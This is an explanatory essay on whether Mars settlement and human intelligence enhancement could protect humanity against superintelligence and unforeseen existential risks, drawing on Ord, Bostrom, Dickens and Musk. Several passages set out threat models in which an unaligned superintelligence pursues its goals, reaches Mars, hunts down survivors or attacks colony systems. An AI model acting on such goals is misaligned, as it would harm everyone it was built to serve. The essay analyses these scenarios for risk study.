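# Space settlement and human intelligence enhancement as protection against superintelligence and unknown threats

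## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some people propose settling space, for example Mars, and enhancing human intelligence as protection against artificial superintelligence. Such a system would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Supporters expect either measure to improve humanity's odds against many dangers, including some that nobody has yet identified. Critics reply that a superintelligence would reach a space settlement, that smarter people would build superintelligence sooner, or that neither measure can be ready in time.

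Three claims are at issue:

1. Humanity should strengthen itself against disaster in general, since the worst danger ahead may be one that nobody can name.
2. Humanity should found self-sufficient settlements on other worlds, meaning settlements that could survive indefinitely if all supplies from Earth stopped, so that no disaster confined to Earth can kill everyone.
3. Humanity should make people substantially more intelligent, whether living people or people yet to be born, so that more capable minds deal with superintelligence and whatever else comes.

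People combine these claims differently. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, defends a city on Mars as a backup for civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should help the planet through the transition to superintelligence when it eventually comes.

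### Superintelligence and existential risk

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The definition covers any intellect, so a sufficiently enhanced human would count too. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the arguments in his 2014 book, lists as an objection to enhancement that it is itself a path to superintelligence. The dispute over whether space settlement offers protection is about machine superintelligence.

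Readers in the United States now also meet the word "superintelligence" in a much weaker sense. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set, such as a service that recommends films. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on government websites. The technology industry mostly uses the one-word spelling for the stronger, still hypothetical idea, though Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it is coming soon.

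People fear a superintelligence whose makers failed at alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Such a system could pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes its version of this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and names supervolcanoes and nuclear conflict as other possible sources. A plague that killed half of all people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one. Bostrom's wording refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" where Ord's refers to humanity, which leaves some room to ask whether machines that outlived their makers would count as survival.

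### Hedges and correlated failure

A hedge is a measure that limits the loss if a disaster happens, without having to prevent it. Home insurance is a hedge because it pays for a new house after a fire, whereas a smoke alarm makes it less likely that a fire will destroy the house. A hedge can work even when its owner doesn't know what will go wrong. Someone who keeps a copy of the family photographs at a sister's house will still have them if a thief, a flood or a broken disk takes the originals.

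The copy has to be somewhere else, though. If a disk has a 10 percent chance of failing within ten years, two disks that fail independently have a 1 percent chance of both failing, and three have a 0.1 percent chance of all failing. But if all the disks are in one house, with a 5 percent chance of a fire that would burn everything in it, the chance of losing the photographs is about 6 percent with two disks and 5.1 percent with three, and no number of extra disks will bring it below 5 percent. This is called correlated failure, where one cause makes two safeguards fail together, so the second adds little protection.

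Ord applies the same reasoning to planets in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage that *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes. He thinks the risks of war, disease and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets. He thinks the correlation is almost complete for unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a misaligned machine with abilities as broad as a human's. This is his judgement about what such a machine could do, and people who want a settlement as protection from AI have to dispute it.

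### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished risks by how they depend on time. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does. In his example, a soldier with his head above the parapet is more likely to be shot by a sniper the longer he stays there. People face a step risk once, during a transition, and it ends when the transition does. His example is a minefield, which is no less deadly to someone who runs across it at double speed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls a step risk a "transition risk".

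Asteroids are a state risk, meaning that the total risk grows with time. *State vs. step risk* gives the example that, unless somebody deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. If the yearly chance is p, the chance over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is close to p times T when that product is small. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a figure of 0.0001 percent a year for all natural existential risks together, which is one in a million per year, or about one in ten thousand per century. A self-sufficient settlement on a second planet would reduce the harm from an asteroid impact, though not its likelihood. If the settlement had an even chance of surviving the loss of Earth, the chance that an impact on Earth ends humanity would halve.

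The arrival of superintelligence looks more like crossing a minefield. Bostrom argued that if a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it very fast, the danger would depend on how well people had prepared, and might hardly depend on whether the change took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. If engineers on Earth launch a superintelligence, settlers on Mars go through the same transition, at whatever level of preparation humanity has reached, and distance protects them only if the consequences stay on Earth.

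Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence to bypass surgery. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of dying every day, and the risk adds up. Surgery carries a much larger risk, all at once, but may bring many healthy years. Bostrom uses the comparison to argue that launching superintelligence reasonably soon raises life expectancy for people now alive. The comparison can be useful even to those who reject that conclusion, because it shows that waiting adds risk but can also help, if a better surgeon is on the way.

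A small model, which Bostrom credits to a 2021 paper by Binder, weighs the background risk that accumulates during a delay against the one-time risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when safety is improving, in proportional terms, only as fast as background risk accumulates. If a year of alignment work would raise the chance of a good launch from 80 to 81 percent, waiting that year improves humanity's chances as long as the risk of some other catastrophe during it is below about 1.2 percent. The 2022 paper on AI timelines estimates that a year's delay would cut AI risk by about 1 percent, ten thousand times its estimate of the added natural risk.

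In this calculation, a settlement would make the wait safer. The improvement is tiny if the background risk consists of asteroids and volcanoes, but could be large if unforeseen dangers make up much of it. Enhancing human intelligence would affect the pace of preparation, and perhaps also the launch date, since cleverer people may build superintelligence earlier. An aligned superintelligence might also lower the background risk by deflecting asteroids or founding settlements itself.

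The division between state and step risks is not perfectly clean. *State vs. step risk* infers that most existential risk lies in transitions, because humans cause most of it and human-made dangers tend to be step risks. Yet Bostrom counted war between nuclear-armed states as a state risk, since the chance of war grows for as long as the rivalry lasts. He also concedes that superintelligence may have no single launch, only a series of advances that gradually spread through the economy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* similarly distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe from an accumulative one. If the harm from AI builds up over years, the time spent exposed to it matters, as with a state risk.

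### Two meanings of "unknown threat"

Sometimes people call a threat unknown because nobody knows which danger will come. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, records an argument of this kind from a reader, Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, and nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading out from any of them. There must be a step between the birth of a star and such a civilisation that almost nothing gets past, called the Great Filter. If that step still lies ahead, humanity will probably fail at it. A runaway superintelligence is unlikely to be the Filter, because it would spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. Amodei therefore gave more weight to other dangers, including "unknown unknowns".

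One commenter argued that nobody can slow down a path to extinction that nobody can identify, so the best policy is to outrun it by building self-replicating robots in space as fast as possible. Other readers had doubts about the Filter itself. One thought the hard step was probably the origin of cellular life, which is already in the past, and another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay on its home planet.

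In the other meaning, the danger is superintelligence, but how it would act is unknown. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this through chess. A person playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can easily predict that Stockfish will win but cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does.

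*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, shows how odd this state of mind is with the example of Deep Blue, another chess program stronger than its human opponents. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human observer could estimate the probability of each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, could then choose its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer's forecast would be the same for both programs on any single turn but completely different for the whole game, because a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something the human missed.

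This is why an argument that works for an unidentified danger can fail for an unpredictable one. If nobody knows which disaster will strike, but most of the possible ones would hit only one planet, then a second planet will probably help. For example, if ten disasters were equally likely and a settlement would outlast seven of them, it would save humanity from extinction seven times in ten. The same reasoning does not show that Mars is probably safe from a superintelligence, even if most of the things it could do would leave Mars alone. That would treat the superintelligence as RandomBlue, choosing its actions at random, when it would choose them for their effect on some goal. If the goal required removing the settlers, it would probably choose one of the actions that reach Mars, however few there were. If not, it might leave the settlers in peace. Not knowing its methods leaves both possibilities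 open, so anyone who proposes Mars as a refuge from superintelligence needs a further argument about its reach and its goals.

The commenter's argument for racing to build robots also loses its main premise here. Nobody can slow an unidentified danger, but people can try to slow, forbid or align a superintelligence. These are targeted measures, designed against one named threat. A general measure is meant to lower many risks at once without being designed for any of them, and it is most appealing when no specific threat has been identified.

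Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied a related problem in defending against terrorism. In *Nature plays with dice*, they found that a defender with a limited budget should concentrate it on the sites where it has the most effect if the danger comes from chance. If the danger comes from an adversary, the defender should spread the budget to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, traced the difference to what the attacker can learn. In their example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance, and a successful attack kills a million people if there is no protection. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting either toll to 200,000. In a standard risk calculation, the attacker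 chooses B, so the defender should protect heavily against B alone. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn little in advance, the standard calculation is right.

These results apply only partly to superintelligence. The analysts assumed that the defender can list the possible attacks, which people say they cannot do with a superintelligence. They also counted losses at every site, whereas humanity survives as a species if one self-sufficient settlement does. It is still true that a defence suited to earthquakes may be the wrong one against something that responds to the defence.

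### Where the parties differ

The disagreement over space settlement is mostly about whether a superintelligence on Earth could act against people on another planet, and whether it would have any reason to. The disagreement over enhancement is about whether it would speed up alignment more than it speeds up the building of superintelligence, since smarter people would presumably make faster progress on both. People also disagree about timing. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can accept every other argument for a Martian city or a more intelligent generation and still think that it would come too late. Shelters on Earth are a cheaper alternative, and some people worry that settlements would bring dangers of their own. Even those who agree on all of this may disagree about whether a measure that helps a little against many threats deserves money and talent that could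 go to a targeted measure against the threat they fear most.

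## The case for preparing against a threat nobody can name

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the dangers in his book. Scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Genetic engineering, which makes engineered pandemics possible, was decades away. Nobody had built an electronic computer, and scientists did not seriously discuss the risks of artificial intelligence until the 1950s. The idea that people could warm the planet dates from 1896, but it began to win support only in the 1960s.

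A government that trusted the 1930 list would have prepared for the wrong disasters. Measures that did not depend on the list, such as food reserves, hospitals and competent diplomacy, might still have done some good. This is the basic reason for taking general measures. Ord concedes that nobody can work directly on unforeseen risks, but he thinks broader efforts to "create a world that takes its future seriously" may lower them.

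### Why worse dangers may be undiscovered

In 2020 the writer Michael Dickens used Ord's estimates to argue that the worst existential risk may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet and 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano, both dangers older than humanity. He estimated 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, which people began to worry about in the twentieth century. He estimated 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, which both depend on technology that people are still developing. So more recently discovered dangers tend to look worse. If the trend continues, future technology will bring dangers worse than any on Ord's list.

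Ord gave a similar history in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. He said humanity has always faced natural risks, and the risks it poses to itself became larger only when it developed the atomic bomb. Dickens extended the trend into the future, reasoning that if danger grows with technology and technology keeps advancing, the risk will rise until a catastrophe happens, unless protective technology improves faster. He found this argument persuasive but was no more than 50 percent confident in it.

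Dickens separated unknown risks that are already possible from those that need future technology. Nuclear winter was once a risk of the first kind. The United States had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists did not work out until 1982 and 1983 that smoke from burning cities might darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Such risks mean people are in more danger today than they think. Risks that need future technology add no danger now, but they are a reason to worry more about the next century and beyond.

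Dickens thought that searching harder could reveal some of the risks that are already possible, but probably not those that depend on future inventions. A reader replied that people had described the dangers of AI and nanotechnology long before anyone could build either. Nuclear weapons are also evidence against Dickens's trend, since some of the ways people first feared they would end the world turned out not to be serious.

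### How large the unnamed risk might be

Writers on extinction considered unknown dangers before anyone quantified them. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie warned of "something-we-know-not-what", a nasty surprise from new technology, like the hole in the ozone layer. Bostrom included a catch-all category in his 2002 list of existential risks because he thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant one.

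Dickens knew of only two numerical estimates, Ord's and one from *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation. The table compares some of their figures for the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 770,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300,000 |
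| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | between 0 and 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two estimates of the risk from unknown dangers differ by a factor of about thirty, but both rank these dangers near the top. Pamlin and Armstrong put them above every danger they could name, except possibly AI. Ord put them level with engineered pandemics and behind only AI. If AI is excluded, unforeseen dangers make up more than a third of the remaining risk in his list.

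Ord's categories do not exactly match Pamlin and Armstrong's. Ord's figure covers only human-made dangers, and he counted the far-fetched dangers he could name, such as hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments, separately at 1 in 50. Pamlin and Armstrong grouped such dangers with the unknown ones. Their examples include a pollutant that sterilises everyone and computer games so addictive that people die rather than stop playing. They argued that absurdity is a poor guide to risk, since many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous in the past.

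Neither estimate rests on data. Pamlin and Armstrong relied on experts' best guesses and on the observation that unexpected events have happened repeatedly. They also gave a 5 percent chance of an unknown disaster that could set off a permanent collapse, even if only indirectly. For AI they gave only a range, and called it the global risk "where least is known". They were writing in 2015, before anyone had systems like today's to study, and they noted that the only existing estimates came from a small group that included many AI enthusiasts.

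Ord called his numbers his own judgement and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought this understated the uncertainty and that such estimates might well be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He was surprised that Ord rated the existential risk from unforeseen dangers about 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. Aird suggested that if Ord is roughly right, people who want to protect the long-term future should perhaps put more effort into broad work, such as helping institutions make better decisions.

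Ord might have given an even higher estimate. According to Dickens's account of an 80,000 Hours interview from the same year, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he didn't mainly because he expects people to be much better at guarding against existential risk by the time new dangers arrive. Dickens replied that this is no reason to neglect unknown risks today, since working on them now may be what brings about that improvement.

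The number should not be close to zero even when every expert is reassuring, because the experts may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their theory is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is wrong, the real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times their figure. Pamlin and Armstrong argued that, for speculative dangers, most of the risk comes from the chance that the experts' model is mistaken.

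Another approach estimates the total risk of extinction and subtracts the known dangers. The doomsday argument, which Leslie and others developed, treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people were going to live, it would be surprising to be among the first hundred billion or so, so our early position is evidence for an earlier extinction. Dickens thought nobody understands such reasoning well enough to draw strong conclusions from it, and his own argument does not rely on it.

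### Whether new risks only look large

Dickens considered the objection that recent dangers may look bad only because people know so little about them. Ord gave the example of someone who has just learned about asteroids, who might think them a very plausible cause of extinction until they considered that humanity has survived them for 200,000 years. New dangers have no such record. If people start with exaggerated fears and correct them as evidence comes in, the newest danger on any list will look like the worst, whether or not it is.

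Dickens was not convinced, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once, so the record of at least one recent danger is not reassuring. A reader suggested that a few decades of advanced AI and biotechnology without a catastrophe would be good evidence that these technologies are safer than they look, but that people in 2020 did not yet have that evidence.

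The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, has since put the objection into a simulation. It models the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the highest of many rough estimates to be too high. The simulation creates a hundred threats, most with a tiny true probability of ending humanity. An imaginary evaluator estimates each probability, and the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. In the median run, the evaluator overestimated the threat it ranked highest by a factor of 60,000. With only ten threats, the factor was around 1,000.

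In a second simulation, the evaluator knew fifty of the threats well and could only speculate about the other fifty. The highest-ranked speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the highest-ranked familiar one, although the familiar one was really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. Since people know least about the newest dangers, the trend that Dickens noticed could come from guesswork alone.

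The size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can check. titotal had to assume a distribution for the true probabilities, and chose one that fits earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks. Other settings shrink the effect, and a few extreme ones reverse it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter sceptical of AI catastrophe, makes the related argument that nobody should base policy on such forecasts.

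These criticisms weaken the extrapolation from Ord's numbers more than they weaken his 1930 example, since scientists in 1930 did not know about fission. They may even strengthen the case for general measures over targeted ones. In the first simulation, ranking more threats barely helped the evaluator find one that was actually more dangerous. An evaluator in that position would do badly to spend everything on the top-ranked threat. A measure that worked against all hundred would look better by comparison, though it would reduce risk by less than the inflated estimates suggest.

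Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk do not automatically strengthen the case for protection. If every century carries a 20 percent chance of ending humanity, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all the danger from this century raises that to five. If the risk is 1 percent per century, removing this century's danger raises the expectation from 99 centuries to 100, which is also a gain of one century. Protection becomes far more valuable if the danger is high now but will fall sharply later, which Thorstad calls a "time of perils".

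Dickens's worry that technology will keep producing new dangers fits a steady risk of 20 percent per century better than it fits a temporary time of perils. If the risk is steady, the most valuable measures are those that last. Halving the risk in every century, from 20 to 10 percent, would raise humanity's expected survival time from four centuries to nine. A permanent improvement in humanity's general defences might achieve this, but removing one named danger would not if another took its place.

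### Three layers of defence

People can prepare for a danger without knowing what it is, because anything that kills everyone has to start, grow until it affects the whole world, and reach the last survivors. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes a layer of defence at each stage. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover.

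They wrote the probability of extinction from a given risk as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. If c is 10 percent, g is 20 percent and e is 5 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. Halving any of the three halves the result. Percentage points are a misleading measure, since taking five points off c would halve the risk, while taking five points off g would cut it by only a quarter. The best use of extra money is therefore wherever it buys a halving most cheaply.

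Spending on all three layers makes sense because each has diminishing returns. If the first halving of risk in any layer costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion, then spending $7 billion on prevention alone buys three halvings and leaves one-eighth of the original risk. The same $7 billion could buy two halvings in prevention, two in response and one in resilience, leaving one thirty-second. A budget of $1 billion would buy only one halving, in a single layer, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading the money only when the budget is fairly large.

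They also make an exception for layers that cannot do much. A large asteroid would cause damage around the world almost at once, so g is close to 100 percent and very hard to halve. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and on securing food for the aftermath.

Some of their recommendations suit dangers that nobody has identified. They call a risk "unseen" if a small group could trigger it without knowing, for instance by developing a new technology, and "latent" if large numbers of people are unknowingly causing the harm, as people did for decades with asbestos. They suggest guarding against both through good risk management at institutions that do potentially dangerous work, regular searches for new hazards, and reliable ways for warnings to reach people in power. For the response layer, they recommend detecting damage early, keeping emergency capacity ready, and making sure the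 disaster cannot disable the plan, for example by not keeping the instructions for a power cut on a computer. For resilience, they discuss food supplies, refuges and, in future, settlements on other planets.

Preventing a disaster usually requires some idea of its cause, but a store of food is useful after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or something nobody has imagined. The less people know about a danger, the more they have to rely on response and resilience.

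Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also want people to protect the layers of defence themselves. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the crowding meant that taxiing planes could not keep to a separate route from planes taking off. The attack contributed to the collision indirectly, by removing the safeguard that would have prevented it. Similarly, a regional war that killed relatively few people might make extinction more likely if it stopped countries from cooperating against the next threat.

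The framework does not settle how much to spend on unknown dangers. It leaves out how work on one layer can help or harm another. It also leaves open whether additional money should go to one specific risk, to a class of risks, or to weaknesses that affect them all.

### Species capacity

In *AI alignment is not enough*, the blogger Schonger argued that preparation for a threat nobody can specify has to consist of general abilities. He called these "species capacity", by analogy with "state capacity", a government's ability to get things done. Species capacity belongs to all of humanity, including companies and ordinary people. His main example is Covid, when scientists developed vaccines quickly and companies produced them in huge numbers. People around the world could also protect themselves against a new virus because they already understood that germs cause disease.

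Schonger also argued that the fatal threat is likely to be unfamiliar, because people who see a danger coming become afraid and act to prevent it. This is only partly true, because people also fail to stop dangers they know about. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe "commons" risks, where people know about the harm but each has an incentive to carry on, and "conflict" risks, where people cause the harm deliberately. People have known about the danger of nuclear weapons for eighty years and have not got rid of them.

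The Covid example also shows that general abilities can create dangers. The biology that produced vaccines so quickly could help someone design a worse virus, and people in 1930 who wanted to strengthen humanity in general might well have funded more physics, which later made nuclear weapons possible. An ability protects people only if it does more to contain dangers than to create them. Stored food and an understanding of hygiene clearly meet that condition, but it is less clear that general scientific talent does.

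### Whether AI outweighs the unknown

Dickens found one reply to his own argument compelling, though he was not sure of it. Humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent machine could take control of the future from them, while most unforeseen dangers would not change who is in charge. An aligned superintelligence might also remove the other dangers, known and unknown, which would make preparing for them less important. He acknowledged that some undiscovered consideration might matter even more than who controls the future, but he could not say what it would be.

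He was less impressed by the suggestion that no unknown risks remain. To test it, he tried to list every category of existential risk and gave up after about a dozen, including a worldwide loss of the motivation to have children. A reader suggested, as a compromise, that Ord's categories are broad enough to cover most of what could happen but may contain unknown dangers, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

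General preparation may do little against a hostile superintelligence. Pamlin and Armstrong wanted much more investment in general resilience against unknown risks, but judged that such measures would be "of little use against intelligent AIs", except perhaps in the aftermath of a conflict. In their view, an AI would turn on people only if it expected to win, and one that could bring down civilisation could also hunt down the survivors. In terms of the three layers, e would be close to 100 percent, and under the halving rule most of the money would go to prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that an intelligent enemy can anticipate its victims' plans for survival.

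Pamlin and Armstrong also described a milder possibility. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, there may be many AIs of differing ability, with none dominant. People might then contain an attack or rebuild afterward, and general resilience would matter more.

Anyone who proposes a general measure as protection from superintelligence has to explain at what stage it would help. Supporters of human intelligence enhancement expect it to help at the start, by making people better able to align AI or to hold off building it. Supporters of space settlement expect it to help at the end, by keeping some people out of the AI's reach.

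## The case for settling other worlds

Advocates of space settlement argue that a single disaster could destroy a civilisation on one planet but probably not one on two. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, SpaceX wrote that relying on one home planet "constitutes a single point of failure and carries existential risk" (quoted in Zitelmann, *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, 2026). Engineers use "single point of failure" for a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine, such as the only pump in a cooling system, and they usually fix the problem by adding a second one.

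This argument doesn't depend on knowing what the disaster will be. SpaceX described the threats to a one-planet civilisation as "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale" in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the framework of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a settlement would lower e, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Musk also gave a reason to hurry at a presentation of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, when he said the window for settling other worlds might stay open for a long time or only a short one. The space blog Behind the Black also quotes him as saying "civilization is feeling a little fragile these days". Only a rich and technically capable Earth can found a settlement, so a collapse could end the chance of building one even if most people survived.

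SpaceX and Musk have money at stake in this argument. Zitelmann points out that a prospectus is partly a marketing document. According to *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026), Musk will receive a billion extra shares only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony of at least a million people exists on Mars. A colony of a million people that depended on cargo from Earth might meet the colony condition, but it would not survive long without Earth.

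SpaceX also gave AI as a reason for urgency. The company wrote that AI could speed up space exploration and that AI needs more electricity than power grids on Earth can easily supply, not that settlers would escape it. SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, so the best-known company working to settle another planet is also building the technology that many people most want such a settlement to protect them from. In the first three months of that year, its capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and $1.1 billion on its space business.

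### Hassabis's objection and Thiel's account

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, told Musk that AI could be a threat on Mars too. The investor Peter Thiel described the exchange to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in June 2025, and the blog New Savanna (2025) reproduces the passage. In Thiel's version, Hassabis said he was working on the most important project in the world, a superhuman AI. Musk replied that his own was the most important, because he was making humans an interplanetary species. Hassabis answered that his AI "will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk went quiet.

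Blaze Media's *'There's nowhere to go'* makes the same claims in the same order and ends with the same silence. It also credits Thiel with bringing the two men together. But both versions come from one interview, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Thiel was recounting only the "rough conversation" thirteen years later.

Thiel thought the remark took until 2024 to sink in. That year he told Musk that he wanted to leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk answered that there was nowhere to go. About two hours after their dinner, Thiel concluded that Musk no longer believed in going to Mars. Thiel said Musk had come to think that the American government and "the woke AI" would follow the settlers. Musk is quoted only as saying that there was nowhere to go, and the rest is Thiel's interpretation.

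Thiel also limited his claim to Mars "as a political project", a place to build a different kind of society. UnHerd (2025) noted that a month before the interview Musk had told Fox News that colonising Mars was essential to the long-term survival of civilisation. Musk could consistently hold both views, because a settlement that could not escape Earth's governments might still survive an asteroid that hit Earth. He has also denied that Mars would be an escape for the rich. In remarks that Digital Trends reported before Starship had flown, he compared going there to exploring Antarctica, very dangerous but exciting for those who survived. If Musk did accept that an AI would follow people to Mars, though, that would weaken the survival argument as well as the political one.

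### What distance can do

In July 2026 Musk argued in public that distance would give some protection even from AI. *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии* (2026), a Russian report whose title means "The huge distance to Mars = quarantine from a pandemic", summarizes his post. The journey to Mars takes about six months, which works as an automatic quarantine, so a deadly pandemic could not immediately spread between the planets. A computer virus or an AI attack could travel at the speed of light, but Mars is about 4 to 20 light-minutes away, and Musk thought people might use that time to prevent the attack. He conceded that Mars would not remove every risk, but claimed it would greatly reduce the risk of consciousness disappearing.

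The quarantine argument is fairly strong. If a virus makes people ill within two weeks, infected passengers will fall ill more than five months before they land, and the settlers can refuse to let them in. Earth and Mars line up for an economical crossing only about once every 26 months, so most outbreaks on Earth would begin when no ship was about to leave. Quarantine gives less protection against an infection that can stay hidden for longer than the journey, as HIV often does.

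The delay in signals is harder to turn into protection, because a warning from Earth travels no faster than an attack. If someone on Earth sends a warning at noon and the attacker sends a malicious program at one o'clock, the settlers will have an hour to prepare, whether Mars is 4 light-minutes away or 20. If the attacker sends the program first, the warning will arrive after it. The settlers' notice depends on how early people on Earth see the danger, not on the distance.

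Distance slows down an attacker who has to probe a system and react to its answers. Each exchange between Earth and Mars takes between 8 and 40 minutes. A break-in that needs fifty exchanges might take seconds between two computers on Earth, but about 7 to 33 hours from Earth to Mars. The settlers might notice in that time and switch off their antennas. An attacker could avoid the delay by sending a program that works on its own once it arrives, so the protection depends partly on how capable the attacker is.

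The delay also creates a risk for the settlers. Roytburg points out that a colony would need robots to build homes, grow food and make fuel, and that the AI controlling them would have to run on Mars because of the delay. If that AI came from the same developer as the systems on Earth, it might have the same hidden flaw, and both could then fail without any signal passing between the planets.

Musk wrote in the July post that the idea of exploring space inspired him far more than reducing risk did, and that people might one day meet aliens or find the ruins of their civilisations. He also called Mars a step toward settling millions of stars, which he thought would lengthen the probable lifespan of consciousness by many orders of magnitude.

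Musk's emphasis on consciousness leaves open whose survival would count. He has long warned that humanity may turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) covers his newer suggestion, from October, that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still has concerns about AI safety. Someone who wants consciousness to continue might accept conscious machines as successors, while someone who wants people to survive would consider the backup a failure.

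### A copy of human knowledge

In December 2026, on the first episode of Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*, Musk proposed storing a copy of as much human knowledge as possible on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. According to Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, he had in mind a major natural disaster, a thermonuclear war, or a rogue superintelligence that destroyed everyone or almost everyone.

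Musk cited the fall of Rome as a precedent. He said the Romans could build aqueducts, but Europe then forgot how and spent five hundred years stuck in the mud. Clubic's *Elon Musk veut créer une "sauvegarde" du savoir humain sur la Lune* qualifies this account, noting that Western Europe lost some skills but innovation did not stop. Musk also took inspiration from Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, in which scientists foresee the collapse of a galactic empire and preserve its knowledge on a remote planet to shorten the dark age that will follow. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere construir una “biblioteca” fuera de la Tierra*, a copy of the book etched in glass is in the Tesla that SpaceX launched into space in 2018.

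Musk has held versions of this idea for years. Digital Trends quotes him as wanting "enough of a seed of human civilization somewhere else" to shorten the dark ages after a third world war. In 2025 he announced a plan to turn Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopaedia, into an "Encyclopedia Galactica". According to Rambler's *Илон Маск задумал создать базу данных человечества и отправить ее в космос*, physical copies would go first into orbit around Earth and later to the Moon and Mars. In the December interview, he gave no schedule, budget or storage method.

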